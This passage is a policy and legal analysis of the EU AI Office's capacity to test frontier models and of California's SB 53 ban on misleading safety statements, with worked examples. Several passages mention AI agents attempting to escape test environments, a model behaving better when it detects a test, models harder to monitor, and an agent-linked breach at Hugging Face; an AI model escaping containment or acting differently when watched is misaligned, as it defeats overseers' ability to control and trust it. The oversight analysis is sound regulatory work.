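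Recruiting has been slow even for senior posts. The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024. The following May, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission had received dozens of applications but had not filled the post. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Mätzler notes that his role includes supporting model tests.

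The published budget figures date from 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's budget at €46.5 million. In a call for tenders that year, the Commission also offered contractors about €9 million to develop risk scenarios and tests in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. If the Commission fills every advertised post and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 110 people at the end of 2027. Some of them will work on other things, because the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for many products that companies build on their own models. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Omnibus, the office will get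 adequate resources for this. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported in November 2025 that the office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under official supervision.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, but it started with more people and money for testing than the AI Office. An undated opinion article in the European Business Review put the institute at over 150 staff, all working on advanced AI, when the AI Office had about 85, only 30 of them working on the AI Act. The AI Office has since grown by more than half, so the comparison is out of date. Transformer reports that the institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's budget, and that at least two AI Office staff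 moved there in 2025. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that it can work like a start-up because it is free of much of the usual government bureaucracy.

These advantages seem to have mattered more than legal powers when the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos while the Commission was still in talks with the company. Pisonero Hernández later reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, so the episode is weak evidence of what the office can obtain now.

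California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services need lawyers and investigators, but SB 53 gives them no testing that would require evaluators. If the Attorney General doubted a published claim about a model, the office would have to build a case from documents and witnesses, or pay experts to test the public version. The state has gained some specialist knowledge from Michael Chen, who co-wrote Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* and has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

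### What one evaluation takes

Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation sets a budget or duration for an evaluation, but a rough calculation indicates the scale. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its agent tries to break out of a closed test environment less than once in every 1,000 tasks, and the office wants to check this. The staffing and running times below are assumptions for illustration.

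The testers need the same version of the model that the developer tested, with the same tools and the same safeguards switched on or off. Otherwise a different result proves little about the claim.

They also need enough runs. If the true rate of escape attempts is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in n runs is 0.999 to the power of n, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 runs. At four hours per run, 3,000 runs take 12,000 hours. With 100 copies of the agent running at once, the tests finish in five days. If the provider allows only five copies, they take 100 days, so the Commission's power to set a minimum volume matters. The regulation does not settle who pays for the computing.

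Experts spend most of their time preparing the test and reading the results. Two engineers who spend four weeks building a realistic environment use 320 hours. If software flags one in ten of 3,000 runs as suspicious and each flagged run takes an hour to read, the reading adds 300 hours, or about two weeks for four people. The whole test uses about 16 weeks of one person's work over seven calendar weeks, not counting the time to write the report or hear the company's objections.

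This covers one claim about one risk, and the Commission's list of systemic risks also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testing how much a model helps with a biological weapon requires biologists who understand the weapon as well as engineers who understand the model. On these assumptions, a unit of 40 could run several evaluations a year if it had no other work, and it would mainly lack specialists and early access.

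Early access matters because Article 92 doesn't require a company to delay a release while the office tests. Seven weeks would often fit into the period when a company uses a new model only internally. But if the Act doesn't apply to models before they go on the market, the office may be unable to insist on access until then.

### What a test can show

| Question | Developer's documents | Test of the model |
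|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Results of tests the developer chose | Results of tests the regulator chose |
| Do the safeguards work? | Which attacks the developer tried | Whether other attacks succeed |
| Is the model on sale the one the developer described? | The developer's word | A direct comparison, given access to the hosting computers |
| Did an agent escape last July? | Logs and incident reports | Only whether a similar escape is possible |
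| Do staff follow the published safety framework? | Internal messages and records | Nothing |

A test can refute a sweeping claim with a single example. If a company writes that its safeguards block all requests for help with a nerve agent, one successful request proves it wrong. No test result can prove a model safe. In the example above, a test with no escape attempts in 3,000 runs would support the developer's claim, but it would probably miss much rarer behaviour. An agent that attempts an escape once in 100,000 tasks would do so about ten times a day if it carried out a million tasks a day. Testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt.

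A test can also miss a capability if the testers do not find the right prompts or tools, which a more skilled user might find later. The results may no longer hold after the developer updates the model. A model may behave better when its instructions look like a test. Testers might detect this by inspecting the model's internal state during a run, but only if they can interpret what they see. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

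### Whether a small office can make the threat credible

The optimistic view is that the AI Office does not need to test every model, because it can save its formal powers for cases that informal dialogue does not settle. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises to place more trust in companies that signed the code of practice and to send more requests for information to those that did not. The office can therefore concentrate its staff on a few companies and hire contractors for the testing. A company that doesn't know which of its claims the office will test has a reason to make all of them accurate.

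Christoph draws a partly encouraging lesson from the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he says platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. He adds that the team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

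The opposing view is that the AI Office is too small for companies to take the threat of a test seriously. Contractors can run tests, but the office's own staff must choose what to test, write the access decision, check the contractors' work and defend the results in court. The developers and the British institute also compete with the office for the few qualified outsiders.

The optimists have the better case for models already on sale, where a delay of a few months is tolerable and a handful of tests a year could keep companies careful. The sceptics are more convincing about tests before each major release, because the office has neither a clear right to early access nor enough specialists to test several models at once. Even for models on sale, the threat of testing works only if companies believe that the office can complete a test and act on it, and by early December 2026 it had no public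 example of doing so. A good first test would check a claim that a company made in reply to an Article 91 request, because the result would show both how the model behaves and whether the reply was accurate.

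## California's ban on misleading safety statements

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives California no power to test models, so the state relies on what companies publish or file, and on the Attorney General's power to sue them when that information is false.

### What developers must publish or file

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), creates four disclosure duties.

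| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
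| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects model weights from theft, and handles a model that gets round human oversight. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a framework can promise very little and still satisfy the law, but the company must keep whatever promises it makes.

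A smaller developer's transparency report contains only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

Incident reports cover only "critical safety incidents", which generally require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The only exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, cites a Politico report that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure rules.

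### The wording of the ban

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are carrying out and complying with their frameworks.

The ban covers statements made in any setting, including blog posts and confidential filings with the Office of Emergency Services. The European Commission might have to argue in court that it can fine a company for a misleading presentation at an informal meeting, but California's Attorney General would not. The ban also applies whether or not a model is on sale, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute.

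The subject matter is much narrower. A catastrophic risk must meet the thresholds for casualties or damage and come from a model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. The ban therefore does not cover a false claim about a chatbot's effect on suicidal teenagers, though other laws may. It probably does cover a false claim that an agent never left its test environment, because escape from control is a listed behaviour and containment is part of managing that risk.

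SB 53 does not define "materially". In fraud cases, California courts ask whether a reasonable person would attach importance to a fact when deciding what to do. By that test, a wrong release date would not be material, but a wrong statement about whether outsiders had tested the model for bioweapons risk probably would be. It is less clear whose decisions matter. In its findings, the legislature mentions giving both the government and the public accurate information, so the Attorney General could argue that a statement is material if it would have changed the behaviour of either.

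The word "misleading" extends the ban to true statements that create a false impression. The exception protects only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a false safety claim without asking the team that ran the tests acts in good faith but not reasonably, so the company is liable. The Attorney General therefore does not have to prove scienter, and the standard is close to the AI Act's "intentionally or negligently".

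The statute does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. California courts generally expect a party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, which would favour the state here. A developer would then have to produce its own records to show what it knew and how it checked.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a company that repeats one false sentence in its framework, a system card and a blog post may have committed one violation or three. To argue for three, the Attorney General could cite a clause requiring courts to interpret the act liberally, and the company would reply that courts usually read penalties narrowly.

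### Smaller developers can break the ban without a penalty

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk binds every frontier developer, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold owes no penalty under SB 53 for breaking the ban or for failing to report a critical safety incident. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also lists penalties only for large developers and adds that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance.

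The gap matters most for well-funded start-ups, which can raise enough money to train a very large model long before they have customers. It does not help a small subsidiary of a large technology company, because the revenue test includes affiliates. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in March stays in the lighter category until the following January.

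Smaller developers still face some legal risk. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General sue for an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation when a business practice breaks another statute, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state to use the same law to enforce AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data that has no penalty clause. A small developer could object that legislators deliberately spared it from penalties, but that argument is weaker against an injunction to correct a false statement.

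### How legislators narrowed the bill

SB 53 replaced a much tougher bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required independent audits, let the Attorney General ask for unredacted safety records, and set penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30 percent for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned an expert report, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener then wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law.

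The bill became milder during 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a ban with no exception for honest mistakes. The committee wrote a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, after legislators had rewritten much of the bill.

| | Bill in summer 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under the ban | Large developers only | All frontier developers on catastrophic risk; large ones also on their frameworks |
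| Honest mistakes | No exception | Exempt if reasonable |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Loss-of-control incidents to report | Those causing death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Those causing death or injury |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Summary filed in confidence |

The summer bill would have made a company liable for a false statement even if it had taken all reasonable care. Companies would probably have responded by publishing less about uncertain risks, which is a good reason for the exception. The lower penalty and the loss of audits are harder to defend this way, since neither protects a careful company from punishment for an honest mistake. The narrower definition of an incident may also have mattered in 2026. Under the earlier wording, the state could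 have argued that the cost of investigating and repairing the Hugging Face breach made it reportable.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They objected that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without legal duties, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million.

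### Five test cases

Suppose a large frontier developer writes in a system card that its model failed 50 attempts to plan a nerve-agent attack, but nobody ran the test. This is the easiest case for applying the ban because the statement is false, concerns catastrophic risk, and would matter to readers. If one engineer invented the figures and deceived the managers, the company could claim good faith, but it would still have to show that it had reasonable grounds for trusting the figures. Courts also often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer.

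A true result from a weak test is harder to judge. Suppose a developer runs a hacking test 20 times and accurately reports that the model failed every time. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of seven has about a 5 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the result does not rule out a dangerous capability. If the report gives the number of attempts, an expert can judge the evidence. If it says only that testing found no dangerous capability, readers may assume the test was much stronger, and the Attorney General could call the statement misleading. The developer would answer that SB 53 encourages following best practice in reports but does not require it, and that no official standard sets a minimum number of attempts. If an internal email had warned that the test was too weak, the developer would probably lose.

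"We believe the risk is low" is an opinion, so the Attorney General could not prove it false merely by showing that the risk was high. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how it was formed. If California courts reason the same way under SB 53, the sentence could be misleading when the developer had not assessed the risk, because readers would expect a developer's view of catastrophic risk to rest on an assessment. In that case, an executive's sincerity would not make the statement reasonable.

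A company can be penalized for breaking a commitment in its framework, even if it makes no false statement. If it commits to two outside assessments before each release and obtains only one, it can't rely on the good-faith exception, which covers only the ban on misleading statements. If it also announces that it followed the framework, it violates that ban too. But SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could drop the second assessment on the day of release and tell the public four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the old version, still on the company's website, misled readers in the meantime.

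Leaving out a bad result can also break the law in two ways. If a transparency report accurately describes nine reassuring tests but omits a tenth, in which the model gave useful help with a pathogen, the report may be misleading. It also lacks results that SB 53 requires, which is a separate violation with no good-faith exception. The company could argue that the law asks only for "summaries", but a summary can omit minor findings, and this one is hardly minor. The company may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A smaller developer doesn't have to publish test results, so omitting one breaks the law only if the omission makes something else it wrote misleading.

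### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, the law's second month in force, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, as a precaution, under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, meaning protections in case the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its overseers.

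An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. In the model's system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy.

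Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on what the ambiguous passage means. The good-faith exception does not cover this charge, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court either that its reading was correct or that courts should accept a developer's plausible reading of its own document. SB 53 does not address whether courts should defer to developers in this way. A rule that always favoured the developer would reward companies for writing unclear frameworks, which is a good reason for a court to reject it.

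A charge of making a misleading statement would be weaker because OpenAI published its interpretation along with the model, so readers could see which safeguards it had left out and why. Its claim that it complied with the framework would probably be protected if a court found that interpretation reasonable, even if the court preferred a different interpretation.

The Midas Project could make its case by comparing the framework and the system card, both of which OpenAI had published. It could not check OpenAI's finding about autonomy, which rested on the company's own tests. Even if the case succeeded, OpenAI might not pay much, because the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation.

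### Free-speech objections to compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and companies have used it to block disclosure laws. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is using this argument to challenge AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome may depend on which of three tests the courts apply.

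| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates the content of speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

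On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continued. He reasoned that the statements the law requires are commercial speech because they give people information they need to choose between AI models (passage reproduced in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only against misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

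xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its appeal it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, replied that the law requires facts that help consumers choose a product, which is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes his brief). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the state, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. It relies on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about drug-price reports to argue that commercial speech includes more than advertising.

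The judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

A win for California in that case would help SB 53 but would not guarantee its survival, because SB 53 requires developers to disclose judgements as well as facts. A developer must explain which capabilities could cause a catastrophe and summarise its assessment of the danger. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, partly because it required businesses to "opine on" those risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold also describe rulings against warnings about the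 cancer risks of acrylamide and glyphosate, in which judges treated scientific disagreement as a controversy. Experts also disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so courts could treat it as controversial too.

California has several good replies. SB 53 requires each company to describe its own approach without making it endorse the state's opinion of the danger. In another 2024 case, about social media companies' reports on content moderation, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state may require companies to disclose their existing policies. Several developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. xAI published one dated 30 December 2025, around the time it sued over AB 2013.

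The requirement to summarize risk assessments is the hardest for the state to defend, because companies have to assess their models against the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The requirement to summarize internal use is easier to defend, because companies send those summaries to officials in confidence and do not have to tell the public anything.

xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. That argument would be less effective against SB 53. Sokhansanj calls the right to redact trade secrets a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of such claims, though it can also reduce transparency.

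### Free-speech objections to the penalty

The ban raises a different First Amendment question from disclosure requirements because it punishes false speech rather than compelling speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all lies as unprotected. But the Court has long held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the ban should survive a First Amendment challenge if developers' safety statements are commercial speech.

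California's highest court has taken a broad view of commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), it held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. A system card fits that description well, as does a claim to business customers that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon.

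A chief executive's essay on whether AI could end civilisation is much further from a sales pitch. Courts usually give more protection to honest errors in public debate, even careless ones, but SB 53 protects an honest statement only if it was also reasonable. A company could plausibly argue that the ban is unconstitutional as applied to such an essay. The Attorney General can avoid most of this difficulty by suing over specific claims in system cards, frameworks and reports to the state.

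### The federal effort to override state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it singled out laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The order does not cancel SB 53, because only Congress, or an agency using authority Congress gave it, can override a valid state law.

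Wiener called the federal position "absurd" and "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He said it was unreasonable for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling the states to do nothing, and suggested SB 53 as a model for a national law.

The California Legislature allowed for such a law in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The Office of Emergency Services can also accept incident reporting under a federal rule at least as strict as California's. But a weaker federal statute that overrode state law could remove the ban without replacing it.

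Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks the federal government is unlikely to override SB 53 soon, because Congress would have to act and voters have turned against AI. He sees a court challenge as the bigger danger. He advocates stronger state rules, so his optimism calls for some caution, but he is right that the executive order leaves SB 53 in force.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

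On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin, the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The duty to report incidents already applies to unreleased frontier models, so the main obstacle in the Hugging Face case was the law's definition of an incident. OpenAI's wording would cover a similar break-in but not an agent that escaped its test environment without entering anyone else's systems. The changes Constantin lists would not alter the ban or the $1 million maximum penalty. California's Attorney General has since sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Wiblin.

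In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires them to register with the state from 2029, and SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, though an audit can help a company limit its legal liability.

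Days later Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the auditor deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend further changes. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the proposals included independently verifying the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. Newsom also asked the experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident.

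The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Independent testing would strengthen the ban most, because it would give the Attorney General evidence about a model that did not come from its developer. Favourable results would also help careful companies show that a disputed statement was reasonable. These were still recommendations when Wiblin wrote, shortly before the legislature's return on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow through on them.

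The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published eight days before the experts' recommendations, deals mainly with how to implement SB 53 as it stands. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the expert group whose report inspired SB 53, and has since joined Anthropic.

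The ban depends most directly on how specific companies' frameworks are. A company can hardly break or misdescribe a promise of "appropriate testing", but it can clearly break a promise that an outside team will make 500 attempts to misuse a model before release. California has few ways to require such precision. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules about which federal reporting standards it will accept, but it does not authorise any agency to specify what a framework must promise. Unless the legislature changes that, the Attorney General would have to sue and persuade a court that a vague framework does not meet the statute's requirements.

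## False statements under general law

SB 53 applies only to companies that train the largest models, and its ban on misleading statements mostly covers catastrophic risk. Older laws punish false statements by any company on almost any subject, but each one protects a particular audience, such as federal officials, consumers or investors. California relied on older law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

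To see how these laws differ, suppose a developer writes in a system card, "Automated monitors review every test run and stop any agent that leaves its test environment." The monitors review only about 60 percent of test runs. The engineer who runs the monitors told her manager this two months earlier, but the employee who wrote the card didn't ask either of them.

### Lying to the federal government

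A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. A prosecutor must prove that the statement was false and material, that the speaker made it knowingly and wilfully, and that it concerned a matter within the government's jurisdiction. An individual can go to prison for up to five years. A court can fine a company up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more.

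Materiality is usually the easiest element to prove. Under the definition the Supreme Court used in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or could influence, the decision of the body that receives it. The agency need not have believed the statement. Wilfulness is harder to prove, because the Justice Department accepts that the speaker must have known lying was unlawful.

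Section 1001 is also weaker than SB 53 against statements that are true but misleading. Several federal appeals courts do not allow a conviction for literally true statements. If the developer had written only that "automated monitors review our test runs", a defence lawyer could argue that this was literally true. Another clause of section 1001 covers concealing a material fact, but courts generally apply it only when another law required the speaker to disclose that fact.

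Section 1001 covers only statements that belong to a federal matter, so a false blog post can fall outside it. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. The Supreme Court held that section 1001 applied because the FBI had authority to investigate kidnappings, even though nobody had required him to say anything. A system card on a company's website is addressed to the public, and no federal statute requires developers to publish one, so a prosecutor would struggle to name the federal matter it concerns.

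Section 1001 applies if the developer emails the same sentence to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers, even if the developer volunteered the information. This is because the sentence could influence which tests the centre runs. Section 1001 would also apply if the developer attached the system card to its answer to an FTC demand.

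Courts have upheld section 1001 convictions for lies told to private firms or state agencies when a federal agency had a stake in the answer, for instance because it was paying for the work. In Congress, section 1001 covers false statements in a committee investigation but generally not in a reply to a single member's letter. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that members of Congress had demanded that OpenAI hand over key records about the Hugging Face attack, with little success. A false reply to a letter making those demands might not have been a crime under section 1001.

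Even if the developer emailed the sentence, the prosecutor would still have to find someone with criminal intent. The writer believed what she wrote, and the engineer who knew the truth sent nothing. If the manager knew the sentence was false and had the writer send it, he would be guilty, since a person who uses an innocent colleague to lie commits the crime himself. Without evidence of that kind the case would probably fail, because courts are generally unwilling to combine what different employees knew to prove a company's intent. A company that was only careless is therefore unlikely to be convicted under section 1001.

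### Deceiving consumers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choice or use of a product. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In the example, it would not matter what each employee knew, because the company had no basis for claiming that its monitors reviewed every run.

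The FTC has already applied this law to a claim about AI and safety. It alleged that Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools and stadiums, had exaggerated its scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The November 2024 settlement required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

Evolv's customers bought the scanners to detect weapons, so the claim clearly mattered to them. It is less obvious that customers care how a developer monitors its internal tests, because the monitoring does not change what the chatbot does for them. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, which helps its case. It could also argue that business customers prefer a careful supplier, or that an escaped agent might attack their own systems. The developer would answer that nobody chooses a model because of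 a sentence about test runs. I expect a court would side with the FTC if the developer had used its safety record to win customers, and would otherwise find the question difficult.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can order the company to stop, and a company that breaks the order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of obtaining refunds for consumers.

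California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim or lost money. The ban on unlawful practices lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. The Nike case arose partly under the Unfair Competition Law. Because it concerned statements about factories rather than the quality of Nike's shoes, it is a useful precedent for statements about how a developer runs its tests.

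Private parties who have lost money or property can also sue, but only public prosecutors can collect the penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted more than 200,000 separate communications as violations, at $1,250 each.

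### Misleading investors

Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, bans materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares not listed on an exchange. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had lied to investors about its technology. The rule can apply to a public statement if investors would reasonably rely on it, so a false blog post that section 1001 does not cover may still be securities fraud.

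A fact is material here if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. The gap in the developer's monitoring might look like a technicality at first. But if an agent escaped and the company had to postpone a release or defend a lawsuit, investors could argue with some force that they would have wanted to know about it.

The main obstacle is scienter, which in securities law means an intent to deceive, though most courts also accept extreme recklessness. The writer of the system card was merely careless, which would not be enough. If the manager had warned the executives who approved the card and they had published it anyway, investors would have a much better case. But their complaint must set out facts that strongly suggest scienter, usually before they can obtain any of the company's internal documents. The SEC can bring a case more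 easily under parts of the Securities Act of 1933 that require only negligence when a company is selling securities.

Developers often state opinions about safety. The leading case on such statements is *Omnicare*, in which a supplier of drugs to nursing homes had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court's rule covers opinions that the speaker does not hold, opinions that contain a false statement of fact, and sincere opinions that mislead because the speaker omits facts about their basis. The Court also said that an opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker knew of some fact that pointed the other way.

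If the developer had written "we believe our monitoring is effective", a few missed runs would therefore not make the sentence misleading, but missing 40 percent of runs might, because investors would assume that the company was monitoring most of its tests closely. *Omnicare* concerned documents for selling new shares, where investors do not have to prove scienter. Several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5, which does require scienter.

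A company is usually not liable for a misleading statement if it says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company that stored fuel oil had not warned them about a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. The Supreme Court held that silence does not break the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even when another rule required the company to speak, but that a half-truth can. A developer may therefore break it by boasting about its monitoring while leaving out a gap, but not by never mentioning monitoring at all.

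### Selling to the government

The False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for payment from the federal government. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

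Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with cybersecurity weaknesses while claiming that the software met security standards. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it billed the government under a contract without providing a safeguard it had promised in that contract.

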